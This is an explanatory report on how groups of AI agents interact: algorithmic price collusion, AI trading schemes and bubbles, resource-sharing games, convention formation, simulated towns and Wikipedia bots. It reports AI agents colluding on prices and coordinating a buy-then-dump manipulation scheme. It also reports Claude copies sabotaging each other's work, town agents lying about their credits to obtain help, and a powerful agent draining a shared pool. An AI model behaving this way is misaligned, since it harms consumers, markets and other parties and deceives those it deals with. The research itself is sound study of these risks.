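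Suppose two ice-cream sellers each charge a high or a low price. Each earns $60 a day if both charge the high price and $40 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, that seller earns $75 and the other earns $15. A seller who cared only about today's earnings would always choose the low price.

Let ρ be 0.9 and α be 0.1. Charging the high price forever is worth 60/(1 − 0.9), or $600. Suppose any price cut starts a 13-day price war, after which both sellers return to the high price. The days after the cut are worth about $450, so the cut is worth 75 + 0.9 × 450, or $480. A program that initially values a cut at $650 will try it, and its estimate drops to $633. After the fourth attempt the estimate is below $600, and the program goes back to the high price. If the rival never responded, cutting would be worth $750 and the program would keep doing it.

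In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether two programs would learn this kind of punishment on their own. Each program chose among fifteen prices and remembered only the last round. A product cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist about 1.92. The programs' profits were usually 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level by the end.

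The team then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and both returned to the old price within several rounds. The first program almost always earned less than it would have without the cut. When the researchers made the programs ignore future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared, as expected if the threat of punishment kept prices high.

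Critics object that this learning is too slow to matter, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. At one price a minute, they would take about a year, during which costs, customers and rivals would all have to stay the same. The year's delay at German petrol stations would fit a rate of one price a minute, but those stations changed their prices far less often.

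A company could speed up its program's learning by training it in a simulation first. But when Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn moved trained programs to new opponents, collusion consistently broke down because each program had learned to respond to the habits of one particular rival. Collusion survived better when the researchers limited how complicated a strategy could be.

Prices also depend on how the programs learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had programs calculate what they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged, and update their estimates for those prices too. Prices then stayed close to the competitive level. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price just charged, so if a low price happens to earn little on the first try, the program may avoid it for a long time.

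### Language-model sellers and the wording of instructions

Language models learn much faster because they start with a great deal of knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in a market like Calvano's. In each round, the model received past prices and sales, wrote notes for later rounds and chose a price. Within 300 rounds, prices settled above the competitive level. The instructions did not mention collusion, and the sellers could not communicate.

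The researchers tried two sets of instructions. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit, but one added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Sellers with this reminder charged less, though still more than the competitive price. Sellers without it made close to monopoly profits. They also wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars, which may explain the difference. A shopkeeper could write either version innocently, and neither would look suspicious to an investigator.

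Researchers have since tested other market rules. Ryan Lin and colleagues gave language-model sellers several products, and the sellers tended to divide the market, each specialising in some products and leaving the rest to its rival. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message each other, and that collusion also varied with the underlying model and with pressure from simulated authority figures. These studies suggest that language-model sellers can collude in several kinds of market, but that it is hard to predict how much without testing the exact model, instructions and rules.

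### Two routes to collusion among speculators

Financial markets differ from shops because some traders know more than others, and their orders reveal what they know. In the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the transcript of a conference session, Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, described an experiment with programs that set prices for an asset. The programs typically stopped learning before they reached competitive prices. Foucault said their behaviour was easy to describe but very difficult to predict or explain, so regulators would struggle to foresee how the programs would respond to a new rule.

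In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied speculators who know an asset's true value. The speculators trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond only to the price. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders.

Speculators in these markets collude by trading less. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. If they compete, each buys 400 shares, the price rises by $8, and each earns $4 a share, or $1,600. If they collude and each buys only 300, the price rises by $6 and each earns $1,800. But if one buys 450 while the other sticks to 300, the first earns $2,025 and the second only $1,350. Collusion therefore lasts only if something stops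 both of them from buying more. It also makes prices less informative. In this example, the price reflects half of what the speculators know instead of two thirds.

The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, usually two, that could see only the previous price and the asset's previous and current values. The programs earned profits above the competitive level under a wide range of conditions, but for two different reasons.

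When there is little random trading and many investors respond only to the price, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy. Each holds back as long as the price stays near the level expected when both hold back. If the price moves far from that level, both trade aggressively for a while and lose profit. With more random trading, the programs could not distinguish a rival's large order from noise. The investors who respond to the price absorb some of the programs' orders, which reduces the effect of those orders on the price and leaves more profit to protect. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

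In other conditions the programs learn no such threat but still hold back, because of a learning flaw the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a small order earns $10 on average and a large one $12, but the large order's profits vary widely because random trading affects it more. After a few bad rounds, the program might estimate that the large order earns only $7. It then switches to the small order and stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. After a few good rounds, it might estimate $17, but it then keeps placing large orders until the estimate falls back to about $12. Only the underestimates last, so the programs gradually abandon aggressive trading.

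Each program could earn more by trading aggressively, but its own table of estimates wrongly shows that it could not. Fortune (2025) reported that the programs in effect formed cartels because all of them were making money and so stopped competing, which misleadingly suggests that they were satisfied with their profits.

Less random trading strengthens the price trigger but weakens the learning error, because luck then has less effect on what the programs learn. Giving more weight to future profits also strengthens the trigger but has little effect on the error. The extra profit comes mainly from investors who respond to the price when the programs use a price trigger, and from noise traders when the cause is the learning error.

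The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, because the researchers waited until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds in a row. At one round per second of American trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500. At one round per millisecond, they would take less than a day and about eight and a half years. Fast markets could therefore reach the lower end of the range, but only if their conditions stayed the same.

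All the speculators also ran the same algorithm with identical settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps collusion but is not necessary for it. They also argue that traders would not adopt better algorithms, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would vanish. This is hard to believe of an industry that has spent heavily to trade a few milliseconds sooner. A firm that could be ahead for a year would have good reason to upgrade, even if its rivals caught up later. Similar algorithms are more plausible among firms that buy from a common supplier, since they may end up with similar programs without choosing to.

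More sophisticated learning does not guarantee that traders find the best strategy either. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Their traders behaved broadly like a perfectly informed rational investor but got worse results.

### Speculators that plan ahead

The programs described so far react to the latest price. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives speculators a planning module that estimates how today's trades will change later opportunities. The market also contains investors who buy when prices rise, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every pricing error.

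The speculators learn a scheme that works in stages:

1. They buy aggressively at the same time and push the price above the asset's true value.
2. The investors who chase rising prices start buying, which pushes the price up further.
3. The arbitrageurs bet against the rise but run out of money before they can stop it.
4. The speculators sell together to the late buyers, and the price drops sharply.

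Speculators can also reverse the scheme by selling first to create a slump and then buying back cheaply. No program has instructions to manipulate the market, and the programs do not communicate.

Coordination of this kind is harder than in an ordinary cartel, for two reasons. First, once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan and sell early, because whoever sells first gets the best price. Speculators who expect the others to do this have no reason to start. Second, punishment is weak, because if one speculator holds back at the beginning and no large bubble forms, the rest have little to take away from the defector. Dou reports that the programs overcame both obstacles with compounded price-trigger rules, a more elaborate version of the trigger in the earlier study.

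The destabilising strategies emerged when price-chasing was strong, and the formula for loop gain suggests why. If speculators push a $100 share up by $5 and the gain from price-chasing is 0.2, the share reaches only $106.25, and the speculators' own sales will wipe out most of their profit. With a gain of 0.8, the share reaches $125 and the speculators have many more buyers to sell to.

So far, this result comes from simulations in which investors keep chasing prices. Real investors who repeatedly lost money this way might stop, though new ones could replace them. Goldstein also says early theoretical work suggests humans may still have an advantage over trading algorithms in many cases.

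### Whether language-model traders create bubbles

The planning speculators inflate bubbles because doing so maximises their reward. Language-model traders might also create bubbles that benefit no one, as people often do in laboratory markets. In early experiments, Thomas Henning and colleagues, and separately Matteo Muntoni, found that older models were less prone to bubbles than people, while Ji Wang and colleagues found that newer reasoning models kept prices near an asset's true value. However, two papers from April 2026 found large bubbles with some models and none with others.

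Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment in which people forecast the price of an asset. If F is the average of six participants' forecasts for the next period, the current price is

(F + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. The true value is 60, since a forecast of 60 gives a price of 60. If everyone raises their forecast by 10, the price rises by about 9.5, so forecasts largely fulfil themselves. The loop gain is just under 1, and prices drift back towards 60 unless participants expect a rise to continue.

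Human groups had formed bubbles in five of six markets. Of the fifteen language models, three (o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B) formed large speculative bubbles every time. The model o3 also formed a bubble every time, but its bubbles burst quickly and were mostly not speculative. Qwen3-32B formed bubbles in 40% of its markets. GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

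Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had agents buy and sell shares in an auction. They tested fourteen models, filling each market with twenty copies of a single model. With DeepSeek V3, the price stayed almost exactly at the true value of 14, while with GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B it was typically off by more than 10. Results could differ even between versions of the same model, since the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the share almost perfectly.

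| | Saxena and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' task | Forecast prices | Trade shares and forecast prices |
| Agents per market | 6 | 20, or 24 when mixing two models |
| Length | 50 periods | 20 periods after 3 for practice |
| Source of earnings | Accurate forecasts | Trading, plus a bonus for accurate forecasts |
| Limit on prices | No forecast above 1,000 | Agents' own cash, with no borrowing |
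| Sign of a bubble | Price above five times true value for three periods | Average squared gap between price and true value |

#### Models

The conflicting results make more sense if models of middling ability are the most likely to form bubbles. Saxena and colleagues suggest that weak models don't extrapolate price trends well enough to create a bubble, while strong ones work out the true value. Models in between detect that prices are accelerating and forecast that this will continue. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its bubbles disappeared. This pattern across ability levels would explain why both older models and the newest ones looked safe in earlier studies. But o3, a strong model for its time, formed bubbles in every market.

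Some strong models may also have recognised the experiment. All three models that kept the price near 60 showed signs of knowing the 2008 study or its result, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which nobody had given it. Saxena and colleagues conclude that such knowledge does not explain their main findings. The o3 result supports this, because o3 also recognised the study and still formed bubbles. Even so, a stable price in a famous experiment is weak evidence of how a model would behave in an unfamiliar market.

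#### Instructions

Ouyang and Sui asked their agents to explain their plans before trading. During bubbles, agents wrote about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Their forecasts also followed recent trends: a 10% price rise in the latest period was associated with a forecast about 6% higher for ten periods later, although the true value never changed. The agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do, so their trend-chasing had a stronger effect on prices. Bubbles were smaller when instructions were designed to suppress these habits and larger when they were designed to encourage them. In the forecasting market, encouraging models to extrapolate more aggressively also made bubbles more likely.

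#### Market rules and definitions

GPT-4o Mini, which appears in both studies, was among the worst performers in the auction but formed no bubbles in the forecasting market. Much of this difference comes from the studies' definitions. In the forecasting market, its prices peaked at 58% above true value on average, far below the 400% that Saxena and colleagues require for a bubble. Its typical error in the auction was about 74% of true value, which would also have fallen short of that threshold.

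The rules also explain why the largest bubbles occurred in the forecasting market. Nobody there has to pay for the asset, and a forecaster who expects others to forecast higher prices earns more by doing the same. In the auction, agents started with 25 units of cash for every share, so they could not have pushed the price to fifteen times its true value at the start, though interest and dividends gave them more money later.

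#### Mixed groups

Markets with several different models were much less predictable. Saxena and colleagues combined six models in one market, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of fifty runs with the same setup. In some runs, prices stayed calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed, so a tester who watched only the first half would have called the market stable.

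Strong models contribute to this because they adapt. When the researchers put one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it soon stopped forecasting 60 and instead predicted what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points a round, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made bubbles shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously. It earned 320 points, and bubbles took longer to build up. A firm choosing between the two by profit would therefore pick Gemini-3-Flash, even though it made the market less stable.

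Mixing models sometimes helped. In the auction, adding DeepSeek V3 agents to a market of GPT-4o Mini agents greatly reduced mispricing, but some other combinations did about as badly as a market made up only of the worse model. Saxena and colleagues tested only one fully mixed market, and their markets with five Qwen agents always formed bubbles. The two papers therefore show that a few sensible traders cannot be relied on to steady a market, but they do not establish which combinations are dangerous.

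### Runs, crises and market share

If many investors withdraw early from an investment fund (a run), the fund has to sell assets cheaply, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others will do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) published an interview about an experiment that compared Q-learning and language-model investors in this situation. The Q-learning investors tended to act together, but often they all withdrew too early. The language models followed economic theory more closely, but were less predictable as a group.

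The ECB, the euro area's central bank, traces that unpredictability to the models' beliefs about each other. Staying in the fund and withdrawing can both be reasonable, depending on what others do. Copies of the same model can guess differently about what the others will do, and so fail to coordinate even when none of them has made a reasoning error. The ECB's article suggests giving each investor slightly different private information about the fund's health, which in theory helps investors settle on one answer.

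Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT, described two further experiments at the Atlanta Fed session. In the first, language models faced disguised versions of seven financial upheavals since the Great Depression. They tended to expect real crises to work out fine and to overreact to trivial events. In the second, a simulated market began to move in step and go through repeated crises once adaptive AI traders made up about 6% of it.

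That figure is much more alarming than Kohli's result for automated wealth managers, where sales triggered little further selling even when agents managed 20% of the market. An important difference is that Kedrosky's traders watch the whole market and adapt to one another, while Kohli's follow fixed rules for each client. But Kedrosky described this work in progress only briefly, so it is unclear how much the 6% depends on other assumptions.

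### What carries over to real markets

Goldstein argues that we can learn more about real markets from experiments with AI traders than from experiments with human volunteers. A student playing for small stakes may not behave like a professional trader, whereas researchers can in principle test the same program that a firm uses. That is an advantage, but the market in the experiment is still artificial, and GPT-4o Mini's results show how much the rules and the choice of measure can matter.

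The results that transfer best to real markets show that an outcome can occur without a particular condition, because one clear example is enough to establish this, even in a simplified market. Programs can keep prices high without an agreement, messages or intent to collude, which is why central banks and market regulators take the possibility seriously. Bubbles can form without bad news and without most traders being prone to them.

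Estimates of size and frequency are much less reliable. In most of these markets, a few programs face the same conditions for as long as they need to learn. Real traders enter and leave, companies replace their software, and a manager may override a program that has stopped competing. New competitors could also exploit a group of overcautious speculators. On the other hand, all these experiments used models from early 2026 or earlier, and stronger agents might learn to coordinate or manipulate prices much faster.

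Predictions about whether profits will rise or fall are easier to check against trading records. If speculators' programs collude through price triggers, their profits should rise when random trading falls. If the programs are overcautious because of learning errors, their profits should fall. A regulator who knew which firms used such programs could look for either pattern after a change that made small investors trade less, such as a new fee.

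## Laboratory experiments with groups of language-model agents

Outside markets, agents affect each other through what they write and do, rather than mainly through prices as traders do. Researchers have studied this by placing groups of two to two hundred language-model agents in a shared simulation of a road, a lake or a town.

### Two correct drivers who block an ambulance

For their 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues simulated a two-lane road on which cars had to let an emergency vehicle through from behind. GPT-4 Vision, an image-reading model, described each scene in words. Copies of the language model GPT-3.5 then chose the cars' actions, such as moving to the right lane or keeping the same speed. The copies had no chance to agree on a plan beforehand.

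Ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 runs. The researchers then trained one copy on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. When these two copies shared the road, they failed in 31 of 40 runs.

Drivers pull over for an ambulance to the side they drive on, which is the right in the United States and the left in India. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but if one car moves right and the other moves left, they block both lanes and the ambulance is stuck behind them. Both models had the same aim and each followed its own country's rules, so this is a pure case of miscoordination.

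The specialised models often disagreed about which side to move to, which suggests that the clash of rules caused most of the failures. But the researchers did not test two models trained on the same country's rules, so the training itself may have contributed. A short message between the cars would probably have solved the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to persist mainly where agents must decide in a split second or where communication takes too many resources.

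### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a test of whether agents can share a resource without exhausting it. The agents fish in a lake, graze sheep on a common pasture or run factories that pollute the same river. In the fishing version, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the agents then discuss the results. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If it falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and the game ends.

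If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. The group can continue for all twelve months and catch 600 tons. If each catches 11 tons, the lake holds 90 tons after one month, 70 after two and 30 after three, and the agents empty it in the fourth. They catch only 195 tons in total. The small excess has a large effect because each ton missing after one month's catch becomes two tons missing at the start of the next month, a loop gain of 2.

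The researchers tested fifteen models in all three scenarios. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario. Even the best model prevented collapse in only 54% of runs.

The collapses look like the result of conflicting interests, because an agent that overfishes keeps the whole extra catch while the group shares the damage. The agents may also have misjudged the consequences, since even an agent that cares only about its own long-run catch would want to avoid emptying the lake in four months. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) raises this possibility and describes a hint that researchers can add to the instructions, warning agents that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount.

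Later models did much better in a similar game, as long as all the agents had equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to the original amount. In two of the variations, one agent is a "boss" or a "king" who decides after seeing what the others took. The boss can take at most $30, like everyone else, while the king can take everything that remains. In a third variation, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and can lie about it. Borah tested eleven models and gives detailed results for six:

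| Model | Equal agents | One boss | One king | A king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. Each setting had only five runs, so a single run changes the result by 20 percentage points.

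Borah's rules make restraint easier than GovSim's do, so the success among equals doesn't prove that models have learned to share. Under Borah's rules, agents also earn a quarter of whatever remains in the pool each round. Taking another $3 earns an agent $1 under the scoring formula but reduces its share of the remainder by 75 cents, for a net gain of only 25 cents. A fisher in GovSim keeps the whole extra catch. Even GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded in every run among equals.

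The comparison between equals and kings is more informative because the model stays the same and only its power changes. GPT-5 agents could evidently work out how to preserve the pool, since they did so in every run as equals, but with a king their pool lasted about four rounds on average. Greater ability doesn't reliably produce restraint, since the older GPT-4o preserved the pool under a king in all five runs. In at least some of the runs where the pool survived, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, when there were no later rounds to preserve the pool for.

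A group of agents can collapse even if its members cooperate. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round. The five agents need 35 to survive, so they can't all live on fishing, however well they share.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an Anthropic study quoted on the website skybrian-links, describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model worked on the same program for four hours. Each had instructions to translate it into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

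Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that how these disputes ended depended strongly on the generation of Claude. In one case the agents organised a performance contest and the losers stood down, although the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself.

### Agreeing on a name

Agents rewarded for coordinating can sometimes create a convention without anyone in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with the naming game, previously used with people. In the main version, 24 agents running on the same model choose from ten letters. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random. Each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice, and both gain 100 points if the letters match or lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five encounters. Its instructions describe a game with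 one partner and never mention a group.

Suppose that agent A picks Q and agent B picks M in their first encounter. Both lose points, and each will probably try the other's letter next time. A then tries M with agent C, which also happens to pick M. Both gain points, so they will almost certainly pick M again. Their next partners either match them or fail and tend to switch to M. M succeeds more often as more agents use it, and this positive feedback continues until every agent uses M.

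Groups of agents reached a consensus with all four language models tested. Groups using three of the models took about fifteen rounds, and those using Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. A mathematical model with very simple players produced much the same pattern, so the agents did not need to be intelligent to agree.

#### A bias that appears only with experience

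Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and asked one model, Llama 3.1, for its choice after different histories:

- With no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance.
- After one encounter, it chose M 48.7% of the time on average, which is also consistent with chance.
- After two encounters, it chose M 56.3% of the time.

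The preference came from how the model responded to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. An unbiased agent would return to the earlier option equally often in both cases. Because agents returned to M more readily, M succeeded more often, and the feedback loop amplified this advantage.

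The researchers call this a collective bias that can arise even when individual agents have none. Individual agents show no bias in their first choice, but a single agent's responses to certain histories are already biased. A tester who knew which histories to try could therefore find the bias in one agent. With ten letters and a memory of five encounters, there are ten billion possible histories, so running a whole group is a practical way to find the ones that matter.

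#### How a minority can overturn a convention

The researchers then gave every agent a memory in which only one letter had ever been used, and added committed agents that always chose the other letter. Once there were enough committed agents, all the others switched. In earlier experiments with people, this tipping point was about 25% of the group.

In groups of language-model agents, the share of committed agents needed to overturn an established letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. With Llama 3, a single committed agent in a group of 48 could overturn the weaker letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents, while Llama 2 groups switched only when committed agents made up two thirds of the group. An operator who assumed that the 25% figure for humans also applied to AI agents could badly misjudge how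 easy a group is to influence.

#### Whether the agents had seen the game before

The training text of language models includes research on games like this one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have reproduced published results instead of developing a convention. They showed the game's instructions to fourteen models, ten times each. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one option. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that agreement is unsurprising because the game's rules favour the last letter that matched.

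In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were facing one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. An agent that rigidly followed the best strategy for two players would keep using its first successful letter, and different pairs would settle on different letters. They also point out that knowing the game doesn't enable an agent to predict which letter will win, or explain why a group would abandon an established letter.

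The objection weakens the claim that agreement itself was a discovery, especially since very simple players also reach agreement. It weakens the findings on bias and tipping points much less, because these differed from model to model and the agents could hardly have copied them from research on people.

### Errors passed from agent to agent

Hammond and colleagues also tested what happens to facts as agents pass them along. They collected 100 news articles from BuzzFeed and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, with answers. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in styles such as "Strictly Factual" or "For Teenagers". After each rewrite, a new copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions using the latest version, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

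Accuracy gradually declined over successive rewrites. If each rewrite kept 95% of the remaining facts, only about 60% of the original facts would survive ten rewrites. An editor who compared each version only with the previous one might still accept every rewrite.

The experiment probably overstates the danger for a careful news organisation, because nobody checked the rewrites against the original article and GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025. A wrong answer could also mean that a rewrite had left out a detail, which is usually less harmful than changing it. An article for teenagers may leave out details for good reason.

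Agents can also fail by not passing information on. Anthropic gave groups of Claude agents a problem in which some of the necessary facts were known to only one member. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the groups often failed to use those facts, and their accuracy ranged from 17% to about 85% depending on the model. Messages designed to manipulate agents can also spread through a group.

### Simulated towns

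In November 2026, news stories described unsupervised AI agents that had built peaceful societies or destroyed them. The stories were based on *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Emergence AI. The company created five copies of a simulated town with more than forty locations and put ten agents in each town. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four.

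The agents could talk, work, write, vote and change the town's constitution. They needed energy to stay alive and credits to buy it. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but nobody enforced them, and the agents had the tools to punch, steal and set fires. Each simulation was meant to last fifteen days.

Crime totals for the single-model towns come from Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*:

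| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Political life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate activity |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within a week) | 2 | No votes |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | The most participation, with frequent disagreement |

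Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published records and found that the Grok agents appeared to have died from running out of energy rather than from killing each other. Violence was largely unrelated to survival across the towns. The Gemini town had by far the most crime and lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime and died out because its agents failed to keep themselves alive.

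Akkil and colleagues found deception in the Claude town that a count of crimes alone would have missed. They checked the agents' statements against their account balances and confirmed 18 cases, the most in any town. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down without help, although it still had some.

#### Good agents in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. Grok agents broke the rules against violence, theft and arson in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but committed some in the mixed town.

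The evidence about Claude is very thin, since two agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. The change in Grok's behaviour is much larger, but it comes from only three agents in one town. Those three also had different roles from most of the ten agents in the all-Grok town. Several mixed towns, with models assigned to different roles each time, would give a fairer test.

#### What happened when others rebuilt the town

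Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version of the town because Emergence AI had not released the original software. They kept most of the original instructions and used ten agents running on a newer Grok model. They ran the town 79 times under various rules, for two or three simulated days each time. They mainly wanted to test a safeguard they had helped design, but their results also show how misleading a single run can be.

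Three runs under the original arrangement without enforcement produced 0 to 33 crimes and left two to seven agents alive. In a later study, five runs with identical rules produced 2 to 123 crimes. Akkil and colleagues published one representative run per town and say repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes, though the exact numbers varied.

One character, Anchor, committed 90% of the crimes in that later study. Its instructions came from the original experiment and included the phrase "manufacture productive conflict" and a mention of "physical confrontations". Much of the violence was therefore close to what Anchor had been instructed to do.

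But instructions can't explain the differences between the original towns, because all of them used the same characters. The Claude agent that played Anchor committed no crimes. Crime was also more widespread in the original Grok town, where an agent playing a risk researcher broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions, not far below the town's average. The model and the instructions both mattered, so a test of one model with one set of instructions provides little evidence about other combinations.

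### Whether better models will solve these problems

Hammond and colleagues expect greater capability to reduce miscoordination but not conflict, and the experiments give this some support. Better communication would probably have helped the drivers, and some Claude models were far better than others at combining scattered facts. But once one GPT-5 agent had more power than the others, the agents exhausted a pool they knew how to preserve, and every Claude model that Anthropic tested began a fight over the shared program.

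Companies also train their models to behave in particular ways, though, and this may explain more of the gap between the Claude and Grok towns than differences in capability do. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models instead of each company's best, and both their models and Borah's are well behind the leading ones of December 2026, so the results don't show how today's strongest agents would behave in the same situations.

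Independent researchers have closely replicated few of these findings. Hammond and colleagues' driving and news experiments appear to have been run only once. The naming game worked with four models, but the same team ran every test, and critics of the experiment questioned models individually instead of repeating it with groups. Other researchers have used GovSim widely, but often with different rules. *Theory of Scene* (2026), for example, removes the discussions and the hint about overfishing, so its results would not directly confirm or refute the original findings.

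The rebuilt town is good evidence that the same agents, under the same rules, can produce very different societies from one run to the next. It does not independently confirm that Grok agents turn violent, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted it until it behaved like the original.

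## Observation of bots and AI agents on public platforms and in politics

Bots have interacted with each other on public websites since the early 2000s, in conditions no researcher set up. The longest record of these interactions comes from Wikipedia, which keeps every edit and the account that made it.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

Volunteers write bots to do Wikipedia's repetitive work, such as correcting spelling, removing vandalism and updating links. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted how often these bots reverted each other's edits, restoring an earlier version of the article, in thirteen language editions, mostly between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the period, while each human editor reverted other humans about three times.

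| Edition | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Bots' reverts of each other per 1,000 edits | Humans' reverts of each other per 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 2 | 79 |
| German | 24 | 4 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 185 | 6 | 66 |
| Arabic | 162 | 11 | 44 |

Bots on the Portuguese Wikipedia reverted each other nearly eight times as often as bots on the German one, but they also made far more edits. Per thousand edits, the two rates were almost the same, and bots in every edition reverted each other less often than people did.

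The researchers still saw signs of fighting. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart and could continue for years. Among pairs with any reverts in the English edition, 46% of bot pairs had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and the researchers suggested that differences in naming rules caused it. If so, this was miscoordination, since the bots shared an aim.

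The paper attracted wide press coverage, but its findings surprised Geiger and Halfaker, who had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and studied its bots. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), they collected reverts between bots in seven editions up to the end of 2016, found 561,936 in articles, and looked up what the bots had been doing.

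Two bots that supposedly fought over the article on relations between Japan and the United States were running the same code and correcting a link after human editors renamed the article. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title. An old title then sent readers to a second redirect instead of to the article, and a bot called Xqbot corrected the link within five hours. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and a second bot, DarknessBot, corrected the link again. This restored the text that Xqbot had replaced, so any program that searches for reverts would count it as one bot undoing another's work.

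Cleaning up links of this kind accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Other reverts were just as harmless. For example, when an administrator locks a page, one bot adds a notice and another removes it after the lock expires. Half of the reverts in articles undid an edit that was at least 62 days old. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article.

That last figure is compatible with the 46% of pairs with reverts in both directions because the two studies counted different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across a whole edition. Two bots that repair links on thousands of articles will almost certainly undo each other's edits somewhere, so they look like opponents even if they never return to the same article. Geiger and Halfaker counted each article separately, which is a better test of whether two bots are stuck in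 a feedback loop.

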